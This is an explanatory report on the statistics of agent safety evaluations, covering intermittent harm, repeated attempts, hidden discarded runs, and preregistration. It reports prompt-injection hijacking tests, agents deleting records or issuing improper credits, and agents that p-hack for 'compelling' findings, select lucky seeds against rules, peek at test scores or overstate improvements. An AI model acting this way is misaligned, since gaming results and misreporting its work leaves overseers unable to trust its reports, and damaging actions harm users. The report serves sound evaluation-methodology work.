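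One of the five pairs also exceeded a preregistered limit on errors, with 9 of its 16 episodes ending in an error. Khurdi kept the pair instead of rerunning it. Leaving it out would have raised the miss rate to 62.5 percent, so this departure from the plan did not favour the claim.

Each of the five damaging pairs had at least one clean episode, so none of them caused damage every time. Five pairs are too few to rule this out for other tasks, and the true share of damaging pairs that cause damage every time could be as high as 45 percent. Khurdi also designed 16 of the 20 tasks to produce damage some of the time, so the study shows that intermittent damage exists but not how common it is in ordinary use.

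A single run through all 20 tasks would usually reveal damage by Mistral Small 24B but miss it in Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study. Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 episodes on the approval task and in none on the other 19 tasks, in tests that the preregistered plan classed as exploratory. If its true damage rate on those 19 tasks is zero, a full run would be clean 84 percent of the time. Mistral Small 24B caused damage on three tasks, and by the same calculation its run would be clean only 7 percent of the time.

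### How many clean episodes are enough

If an agent does harm with probability *p* in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.6 on the approval task, *p* is about 0.16. An evaluator would miss the harm 84 percent of the time with one episode, 42 percent with five and 6 percent with 16. It takes 18 episodes to bring the chance below 5 percent.

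That number is uncertain, because five damaging episodes in 32 are compatible with a true rate from 5.3 to 32.8 percent. The evaluator would need about 55 episodes at the lowest rate and 8 at the highest.

An evaluator who has seen no harm has to reason the other way, from the number of clean episodes to the rates that remain plausible. The usual upper bound is the rate at which *n* clean episodes in a row would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

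$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*.

| Episodes, all clean | Upper bound on the rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Khurdi gives somewhat higher limits, 36.9 percent after 8 clean episodes and 20.6 percent after 16, because they come from two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5 percent at each end. By either method, eight clean episodes are weak evidence of safety. Opus 4.6 had only eight episodes on most of the tasks where it caused no damage. If it caused damage 16 percent of the time on a task with eight episodes, it would still have had a 25 percent chance of causing none in all eight, so it may cause damage on more than one task.

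If an agent completes one clean episode on each of 200 tasks, the bound of 1.5 percent applies to its average rate of harm on tasks of that kind, not to its rate on each task. An agent that did harm half the time on two of the tasks and never on the others would have a 25 percent chance of a clean run. The bound also does not hold if the developer reran the agent until no harm appeared.

Khurdi concludes that testing before deployment cannot certify an agent that takes irreversible actions, and proposes a check when the agent commits each one. The data support only the claim that a few episodes cannot certify it. A thousand clean episodes on one task would put a useful upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the failure rate for that task, provided that real use resembled the test. But running that many episodes for every task a company cares about is expensive, and for some harms even 0.3 percent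 is too high. A developer can instead remove the agent's permission to delete records, which makes it unnecessary to estimate how often it would delete them.

### What changes when an agent gets more attempts

Agents can rank differently by the share of episodes that are unsafe than by the share of tasks with at least one unsafe episode. These two measures correspond to pass@1 and pass@k. Suppose one agent always misbehaves on 10 of 100 tasks and never on the others, while another has a 10 percent chance of misbehaving on each attempt at any task. With one attempt per task, both have an expected unsafe rate of 10 percent. With five attempts, the first agent still misbehaves on 10 percent of tasks, but the second is expected to misbehave at least once on about 41 percent.

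*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described early tests of a real agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used hidden instructions to try to make the agent do five harmful things, such as emailing a security code to a stranger. A single attempt succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. When they made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose to 80 percent.

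If every attack had an independent 57 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the agent resisted some attacks almost every time. CAISI argues that repeated attempts give a more realistic estimate of risk when an attacker can easily retry.

Newer benchmarks score agents over repeated runs. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations with a simulated user who may be trying to get the agent to break a policy. Its measure, Fail@k, is the share of test situations in which the agent does something prohibited at least once in *k* episodes. The table shows five of the models.

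| Episodes | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4o | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 16% | 35% | 74% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 20% | 42% | 81% |
| 10 | 11% | 18% | 26% | 51% | 87% |

The models rank in the same order in every row, so more attempts changed how safe each model looked but not which looked safest. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate nearly quadrupled between one episode and ten. It would have reached 26 percent if every situation had carried the same 3 percent risk, so its failures were concentrated in a minority of situations. Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, which writes new messages in each episode.

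*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary office requests with no attacker. In one task, a manager wants to schedule a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent must keep the reason out of a calendar that the whole company can see. Four models each attempted 110 tasks five times, and a task counted as safe only if all five attempts were safe. GPT-6 Astra met this standard on 72.7 percent of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3 percent, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1 percent.

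The researchers also counted the tasks on which a model was safe at least once. Together, the two measures describe the two weakest models more fully.

| Result of five attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safe every time | 26 tasks | 10 tasks |
| Safe at least once, but not every time | 25 tasks | 47 tasks |
| Unsafe every time | 59 tasks | 53 tasks |

Gemini looks safer than DeepSeek if every attempt at a task must be safe, but less safe if one safe attempt is enough. These counts do not show which model has the lower unsafe rate per episode, because they omit how many attempts were unsafe on the tasks with mixed results.

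They also limit how far Khurdi's main finding extends. On about half the tasks in BARC-Bench, each of these models was unsafe in all five attempts, so a single episode would have caught the problem. Task selection probably explains much of the difference, since Khurdi aimed for tasks that go wrong some of the time, while BARC-Bench kept tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed. A company can't use either set of tasks to estimate how often its own agents' failures will be intermittent.

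A strict measure magnifies the judge's mistakes, since one false alarm in five attempts is enough to fail a task. If a judge wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe episodes, an agent that was always safe would still fail about 10 percent of tasks. The BARC-Bench judge, a language model, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90 percent of the time. An agent can also score well through inaction, because stopping to ask the user for a decision counts as safe.

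### Unequal numbers of attempts

A comparison is misleading if one side gets more attempts than the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two ways of attacking a chat model. The original researchers reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent and concluded that the method with the higher rate was more effective.

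For that method, they had generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success. For the other, they had generated one response. A request that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to measuring survival after two years for one medical treatment and after three years for another. The method with the higher success rate might still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

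They also tested how much repetition alone can achieve. They gave a small Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, repeating each one 50 times in its original wording, with settings that made the responses more varied. The model complied at least once with 83 percent of the requests. The other study had reported 31 percent for the plain requests with one attempt each, and 88 percent for its best attack with about 50 attempts each. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent advantage over plain requests may have come from the extra attempts.

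The same mistake could reverse a comparison between agents. In the BLINDSPOT results, GPT-5.6 Sol fails in 11 percent of situations with ten episodes per situation, and GPT-5.6 Terra fails in 9 percent with one. A reader who saw only those figures would conclude that Terra was safer, although Sol has the lower failure rate whenever both run the same number of episodes.

Allowing fewer attempts makes a defence look better and an attack look worse. For GPT-4o, the developer of a defence would prefer to quote 23 percent and the developer of an attack 51 percent, and both figures would be accurate. Either choice may be innocent, since a single attempt is cheaper to run and a real attacker may well try many times. But anyone who tests a new defence with one attempt and compares the result with an undefended agent's ten-attempt score from an attack paper will report a safety gain even if the defence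 does nothing.

### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Other evidence suggests that repeating a safety benchmark changes its results little. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tampered-with skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and files. The researchers ran 60 of the 155 cases three times with GPT-5.4 in the Codex scaffold. The attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 cases, an average of 43.9 percent with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that their overall results are reasonably robust to the agent's randomness, at least for this set-up.

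The two runs with 25 successful attacks each differed more than their totals suggest. The 60 cases fall into six risk domains of ten cases each. Between these runs, the number of successful attacks rose from 5 to 7 in one domain and from 2 to 6 in another. It fell from 3 to 2, from 7 to 5 and from 4 to 1 in three others, and stayed at 4 in the last. The increases and the decreases each add up to six, so at least 12 of the 60 cases, or a fifth, must have had a different outcome in the second run.

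As on the capability benchmarks, changes on individual cases cancel out in the total, and more completely on a larger benchmark. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as safety monitors on 1,139 recorded episodes, in which the monitor had to decide when to interrupt an agent. If every verdict on a benchmark of that size were a fair coin toss, the overall score would still have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. A steady average is therefore no evidence that an individual verdict would be the same on another run. Recorded episodes also leave out the variation that an acting agent adds, because every monitor reads the same sequence of events.

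Khurdi describes the same pattern in ClawsBench, an earlier benchmark of office agents. In a pilot with 30 repeats, roughly half the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same task, but the ranking of the tested setups was stable.

These findings are compatible with Khurdi's because the two sets of findings address different questions. A developer who wants to know whether a defence lowers the average attack success rate can learn much from a few runs if the gain is large. When Jin and colleagues gave the same agent written safety guidance, successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 of the 60 cases, a drop of 11.7 percentage points. If the defended agent varies as much as the undefended one, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The guidance probably helped, but its true effect could be much smaller or larger than the measured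 drop. A company that wants to know whether an agent will delete the wrong records in one particular workflow needs many episodes of that workflow, even if the agent's overall score is steady.

The reassuring figures from SkillSafetyBench also come from attacks that succeeded almost half the time, and results for rarer harms would be less steady. If each of the 60 cases had a 1 percent chance of ending in harm, 55 percent of runs would contain no harm, and the rest would have an unsafe rate of at least 1.7 percent.

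## Unreported numbers of attempts

A clean run of 50 episodes is much weaker evidence of safety if the developer made four earlier runs and discarded them because they went badly. The published numbers are the same either way, so readers need to know how many earlier runs there were.

Suppose a defence has no effect, but each test of it has a 5 percent probability of a false positive, meaning a statistically significant improvement due to chance. The probability of at least one false positive in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The right-hand column of the table shows how this affects the probability that a published success comes from a working defence. It assumes that one in ten new defences works, that each attempt detects a working defence 80 percent of the time, and that the developer publishes if any attempt succeeds.

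| Attempts per defence | Chance of at least one false positive | Share of published defences that work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 15% |

Real attempts are seldom independent, because they usually share tasks and often a baseline run. This overlap typically slows the growth in false positives. However much the attempts overlap, the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed 5 percent times the number of attempts. The Bonferroni correction uses this limit, so a reader who knows that a developer made 20 attempts can ask for a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

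Unreported attempts matter most for results that only just reach significance, while very strong results can remain convincing despite many of them. A useless defence would have to be tested about 51 times independently to have a 5 percent chance of producing a p-value of 0.001 or less.

### Which attempts count

An attempt bears on a claim if the developer could have published it as evidence had it gone well, or if its score influenced what the developer published. A complete run that the developer set aside as disappointing meets both conditions. Developers don't need to list runs that meet neither, such as one that stops in the first minute because of a wrong password.

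It is harder to tell whether some runs count as attempts. Suppose a developer watches the refund agent's first ten episodes, sees four improper credits and cancels the run. The run has no final score, but it counts as an attempt because the developer would have let it finish if it had started well. A run with a real fault also counts if the developer looked for the fault only after seeing a bad score. The developer can list such a run with the reason for rejecting it, so that readers can judge the reason themselves.

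Each version a developer tries on the benchmark counts as an attempt, so testing 30 wordings of a defence makes 30 attempts. Trials on practice tasks do not count if the developer then tests the chosen version once on the benchmark, as in a fresh confirmation run.

Attempts from abandoned projects are the easiest to overlook. A team may test five unrelated defences on the same benchmark, drop the four that fail and publish the fifth. The team may regard the other four as separate work, but its published defence is still the best of five. The same selection can happen across a whole field, and no single developer can report the total number of attempts. If 20 teams each test one useless defence once, with a 5 percent false positive rate, and publish only successes, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will publish a false positive, even though no team has hidden a run of the defence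 it describes.

### What benchmark papers disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports that gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but could not tell whether the scores were comparable. They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older non-agent benchmarks. They scored each paper and its public code on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

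| Information | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools and environment | 0.44 | not applicable |
| Model and sampling settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers' lower mean comes from the categories for benchmark details, costs and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold category, which applies only to agents, pulls the mean down, but this is inconsistent with their own figures, which give a mean of 0.36 without that category. The agent papers did slightly better on model and sampling settings, the category that covers the number of attempts per task and how the researchers combined them. The audit is therefore not evidence that agent papers are worse at disclosing attempts.

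The audit is a pilot in which one auditor scored each paper once. Moghadasi and Ghaderi estimate that a second auditor might change two or three scores. Three changes of half a point could narrow the gap between the means from 0.28 to no less than about 0.19, so a gap would probably remain, at least for these twelve papers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also warn that a paper with a low score may describe careful work. They found omissions but no false statements.

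These papers introduce benchmarks, so their authors have less reason to favour one agent over another than someone publishing a new defence does. The audit also didn't cover how many complete runs the researchers had discarded. The template that Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose for future papers has a field for passes per task but none for discarded runs.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined a different set of problems. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether the grader recognizes success, and how well the benchmark's developers report results and limitations. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and none met every reporting criterion. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline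 tasks in τ-bench, because those tasks were impossible and the grader only checked that the agent had changed nothing.

One of Zhu and colleagues' reporting criteria requires a measure of statistical significance. SWE-Lancer, BIRD, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified all failed it. Without such a measure, readers cannot tell how large a difference chance could produce in one run, let alone in the best of several. The criteria also cover open data, known flaws and comparisons with human or trivial baselines, but not the number of discarded runs.

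Poor disclosure makes selection harder to detect, but it is not evidence that selection took place. A paper that omits the number of runs looks the same whether the developer made one run or ten. Public code is not enough to distinguish these cases, since Masters and colleagues found that evaluation software rarely shows even the failed episodes within a run. No study appears to have estimated directly how often developers of agents or safety methods discard unfavourable runs.

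### Attempts that only the developer sees

The best-known documented case involves chat models. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some companies had tested several private versions of a model there and could choose which scores to publish. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators defended pre-release testing as a way for developers to find the version users prefer, and disputed the paper's account of how much this testing distorted the rankings.

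The best of 27 equally good versions would score 2.0 standard deviations above their average by luck alone. If the versions differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, as when a developer deploys the safest of five trained models. New votes on the released version also dilute the earlier lucky votes. Readers therefore can't work out the size of the distortion from the number of private versions, but without that number they would not know to look for one.

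Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a company can also hide failed attempts at peer review by submitting many AI-written papers to conferences and announcing only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one. In 2025, workshop reviewers assessed three papers written by a system called The AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Three papers is a small sample, but the result is more informative than an acceptance reported without the number of submissions.

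### Agents asked for a compelling finding

An AI agent can now run experiments and analyse data on its own, so it can make hundreds of attempts before a person sees a result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measures what happens when researchers ask agents for an attractive result on data that contains none.

The researchers simulated 100 datasets from an invented trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. In the prompt, they asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

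| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant result | Independent tests that would give the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

A single test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5 percent of the time. The right-hand column shows how many independent tests an analyst would have to search through to find a significant result as often as each agent did.

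The false positives came from how the agent chose which analysis to report, not from flaws in the analyses themselves. Programs written by GPT-6-Luna produced significant results 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time when run on new datasets without effects.

The rates come from a prompt that encouraged a search, so they do not measure how often an agent would mislead someone who gave it a fixed test to run. The request is still realistic, because a developer could easily ask an agent to find the clearest evidence that a new defence works.

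### Replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start an analysis again with no memory of the data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result, and to correct the p-value for that dependence.

1. Give the agent the full dataset and a prompt, then save the analysis it chooses, its code and its p-value, *u*.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data.
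3. Run the saved code on every subsample. Put those with a p-value of *u* or less in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group.
4. Give subsamples from each group to fresh copies of the agent with the original prompt. Each copy commits to its own analysis, and only then sees the original one and judges whether the two match.
5. Calculate the share of copies that chose the original analysis in the favourable group, *a*₁, and in the unfavourable group, *a*₀.

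The corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}$$

The formula applies Bayes' rule. If there is no real effect, a valid test gives a p-value of *u* or less in a fraction *u* of datasets. The agent chooses the analysis in a fraction *a*₁ of those datasets and a fraction *a*₀ of the others. The formula gives the chance of a result at least as strong as the original among the datasets where the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent chooses it equally often in both groups, the p-value stays the same.

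The researchers tried this on data from a famous 1994 study by Card and Krueger, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. It reported that employment had risen by 2.97 full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. Fresh copies then analysed subsamples of 150 of the 410 restaurants. They chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6 percent) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2 percent). The corrected p-value is

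$$\frac{0.0252\times 0.126}{0.0252\times 0.126+0.9748\times 0.072}\approx 0.043$$

The corrected value is still below 0.05, but the number of replays was limited, and the upper confidence limit was 0.052. The evidence for an effect is weaker than the agent's report suggested.

The simulated trials show how well the correction works and what its drawbacks are. The table gives the share of datasets with a significant result, using 240 replays for each analysis by GPT-6-Luna.

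| True effect on employment | Agent's own p-value | After replay | Test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 2.0% | 5% by design |
| 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

With 640 replays, the false-positive rate was 5.1 percent. Replay removed nearly all the false positives but missed many real effects that a test fixed in advance would have found. Some of its rejections were correct because, on 12 of the 99 datasets with the smaller effect, the agent had chosen an outcome that the programme did not change. When the agent chose an affected outcome, replay detected the smaller effect 56.3 percent of the time.

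### What the correction assumes

Gunsilius and colleagues limit their method to choices made by the agent. It requires a prompt that nobody adjusted after seeing results. If a developer tries ten prompts and publishes the best answer, replaying the last prompt will not reveal the other nine.

The agent's preference for favourable results must also be similar on the subsamples and on the full data. Agents noticed when a dataset was smaller than its documentation stated and spent time trying to explain the difference, so the researchers changed the documentation to match each subsample. They also drew subsamples without repeating any participant, because an agent might react to duplicate records.

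The method works only if the agent chooses the original analysis often enough to measure, which may not happen with an open-ended prompt. In the simulated trials without effects, no copy chose the original analysis for 19 of 99 datasets, even after 640 replays, so the researchers could not estimate a correction for those datasets. The method also relies on the agent to describe its analysis accurately and recognize a match. In the minimum-wage study, the researchers had a stronger model check the matches.

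Replay would be difficult to apply to agent safety because it requires subsamples that are much smaller than the full dataset but still large enough for the statistical test to be accurate. A tenth of the simulated trial was 200 participants, but a tenth of a 50-task safety benchmark is only five tasks.

### Why an agent's own count is not enough

It would be simpler to ask the agent how many analyses it tried and apply a standard correction. The agents in the simulated trials often did this unprompted. When reporting significant findings, Sol, Sonnet and Opus nearly always corrected for the number of tests, with median counts between 312 and 378. Luna did so in 58 percent of such reports. But the p-value the agents returned as the finding was always uncorrected. Only 7 to 25 percent of the written reports, depending on the agent, gave the corrected value in the opening, so a hurried reader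 would usually miss it.

The counts are also unstable. On the full minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194. An agent counts the analyses it ran, but it might have run others on different data. Gelman and Loken made the same point about human researchers who run only one analysis.

An agent's count of its analyses can also overstate the problem. Sol's correction for all 26 analyses eliminated its finding. Replay, which adjusts only for how much the choice of analysis depended on the data, gave a corrected value of 0.053. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore argue for measuring how the choice depends on the results instead of counting the results the agent saw.

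Agents' statements about their intentions are no more reliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". But when the result was as favourable as the original, fresh copies of the model chose its analysis 2.42 times as often as they did overall. On the minimum-wage data, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked at about 30 results but declined to lead with the most compelling one, and replay found no sign of selection. Yet in the simulated trials, the same model reported false positives 74 percent of the time. An agent's restraint on one task is therefore weak evidence about what it will do on another.

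### Agents that choose among their own experiments

Selection can also be part of a research system's design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system scores its own experiments and uses the scores to decide which to develop or report. Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to make these choices and keep the test data for a final check.

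The researchers gave each system sets of five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score, and asked the system to choose again. A system that ignored the test data would have chosen the same experiments as before.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
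|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. When the experiment that did worst on validation data had the best test score, the AI Scientist v2 chose it almost half the time. If the system then reports that test score, the result is biased in the same way as when a developer reports their best run. These are early systems, and newer ones may behave differently, but developers can easily remove the cause by keeping test scores away from the part of the system that chooses the experiment.

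Agents can also mistake noise for progress while they work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents wrote about their experiments with the logged results. The records came from earlier runs on two tasks: a contest to train a small language model faster and a set of chip-design problems. Of the results that agents called improvements, only 16 percent in the training contest and 29 percent in chip design beat the best result so far. Some agents may have meant an improvement over an earlier attempt rather than the best one, in which case these figures understate how often their claims were correct.

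In the training contest, the agents' judgements were still informative, because only 1 percent of the results they called failures were real improvements. In chip design their judgements were nearly worthless, because results they did not comment on were improvements 31 percent of the time, slightly more often than those they praised. Shi and colleagues attribute the false claims in the training contest to noise, since rerunning an unchanged configuration shifted the score more than most changes to the configuration did. Of 324 follow-up experiments in that contest, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

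The records also contain direct evidence that agents can select a lucky seed without being told to, though such cases were rare. In a third set of tasks, agents had ten hours to improve a small language model by training it further. The researchers identified four cases in which GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 broke the evaluation's rules. In three of these, the agent repeated the same training recipe with different seeds and kept the model with the best score.

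### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Agents do not always favour attractive results. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers. The agent started with ambitious claims but abandoned them when its experiments failed, and both papers reported mainly negative results. The researchers read the logs and code and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a conclusion more compelling.

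This is encouraging, but it comes from only two case studies, and the negative results were not reliable either. The agent often rejected a hypothesis after a quick test on a small or artificial dataset. In one project, it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. In the other, it tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and concluded that no method of that kind would help, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers rejected the papers. Kirgis and colleagues show that an agent can report its failures openly and still draw too strong a conclusion from them. To judge a negative result, readers need to know how many methods the agent tried and whether each test could have detected an effect.

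### Finding the attempts in the logs

Agents have one advantage over human researchers in that software can record everything they do. To test whether such records help a reviewer, Luo and colleagues gave a language model 200 AI-run projects, half of which had selected their results using test scores, and asked it to identify that half. It found 32 percent of them from the finished papers alone and 67 percent when it also had the logs and code. In both conditions it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the other projects, so its verdicts would still need checking.

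Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. The requirement would expose many attempts that a paper leaves out but, like rollout cards, would not reveal projects that the developer never submitted.

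## Preregistering an agent evaluation

Readers can check logs for discarded attempts only if the developer shares the logs. In *preregistration*, the developer publishes a time-stamped plan of the hypothesis, methods and analysis before collecting any data. Readers can later compare the results with the plan and see which choices the developer made in advance.

Preregistration came from other fields. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces its modern form to 1974, when an editor of a parapsychology journal introduced it to make the field's experiments more rigorous. Many psychologists adopted it after a 2015 project repeated 100 published studies and found significant results in only 36 percent of the repeats, compared with 97 percent of the originals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites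 research showing that preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others. This difference could come from less selective reporting or from researchers preregistering riskier hypotheses.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that AI research should require preregistration too. AI conferences and journals did not require it at the time. NeurIPS held preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers.

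### What to fix before the first scored episode

A plan for testing an agent needs to fix the model version, scaffold, prompts, tasks, training seeds, evaluation seeds, number of runs, stopping rule, retries, exclusions, primary measure and comparison. If each of these twelve had only two defensible options, a developer could choose among 4,096 versions of the study.

The preregistered plan should give the exact model version and the dates of testing, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. Alternating between the two agents during those dates also helps, because any change then affects both. Listing the evaluation seeds stops the developer from trying twenty seeds and reporting three, although it does not make the agent's behaviour repeatable. The plan also has to specify who runs the baseline and with how many attempts, since a score copied from an older paper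 may come from a different set-up.

The deadline for registering the plan is the first scored episode, so that developers can first run the agent on practice tasks, fix broken tools and adjust time limits. They can do this as long as they describe the work in the plan and keep the practice tasks out of the test.

### An example plan

Suppose a developer has a new safety-training method for the refund agent and wants to know whether it lowers the unsafe rate. The control is the same training without the safety examples. The plan below covers ten models, 30 runs and 6,000 episodes. The numbers are illustrative.

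| Item | What the developer commits to | Selection it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The new method gives a lower average unsafe rate than the control | Changing the claim to suit the result |
| Model version | One named version of the base model and two saved training recipes | Switching to a model on which the method happens to work |
| Training seeds | Seeds 1 to 5 for each method, and all ten models count | Reporting the safest model |
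| Scaffold and prompts | Saved code, full prompt text, temperature, memory and time limit | Trying set-ups until a gap appears |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks, written by people who did not train the models | Dropping tasks, or tuning the method to them |
| Runs and evaluation seeds | Three runs per model, with seeds 101 to 103 | Best-run reporting |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees a score until all 6,000 episodes have finished, and nobody adds more | Optional stopping |
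| Retries | An episode restarts only if its container fails before the agent's first action | Giving the agent a second chance after a harmful command |
| Exclusions | None. An episode without a verdict counts as unsafe for the new method and safe for the control | Dropping inconvenient crashes |
| Primary measure | Share of episodes with a credit issued before an eligibility check, with refusals in the total | Switching measures or denominators |
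| Comparison | Difference between the averages of five models per method, with a 95 percent interval that must lie wholly below zero | Picking a favourable test or a weak baseline |
| Pilot work | Four versions of the method, tried on 50 practice tasks | Hiding the search that led to this version |

The rule for missing verdicts is deliberately harsh. If the new method still looks safer when every unclear episode counts against it, crashes cannot explain the gain. A developer who expects many crashes could register a milder rule, as long as it applies equally to both methods.

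If a fault turns up after testing begins, the plan can require the developer to stop, fix it, rerun all ten models and publish the abandoned scores beside the new ones. Under that rule, the team whose eligibility tool crashed could still have fixed it, but would have had to publish the first score too.

The developer can still look for other patterns and might find, for example, that the new method seems to help most with angry customers. That result is *exploratory*, meaning it suggests a hypothesis that needs testing on new data. The registered comparison is *confirmatory* because the developer chose it before seeing the data.

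### Vaccaro's list and template

Vaccaro lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as tests of how they negotiate or play economic games. They fall into seven groups: the model, the scaffold and its environment, the prompts, the design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Some are easy to overlook, such as giving one condition a larger token budget, reordering the instructions, or changing how requests are timed and batched.

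Vaccaro argues that experiments with agents carry an unusual risk because they are both cheap and flexible. An experimenter can change nearly everything and try again within seconds. Studies of people are also flexible, but recruiting participants costs enough to discourage endless variations. Ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their standard test sets and metrics leave less to choose. Agent-safety benchmarks are more flexible than ordinary benchmarks but less flexible than agent experiments, since their tasks are usually fixed but their scaffolds, retries and scoring often are not.

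Under Vaccaro's template, the researcher registers exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, sampling settings, retry limits and rules for refusals and unreadable answers. If a language model does the scoring, the researcher also registers its version and prompt. To claim that a finding holds across models or prompts, the researcher has to list them all beforehand and report the results for each, because results from three models named in advance are stronger evidence than the best three results from six models.

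Researchers also use the template to disclose pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is normal, but readers should know if the registered prompt was the one that gave the expected answer. An attestation that data collection has not begun makes it harder to register a finished study as a planned one.

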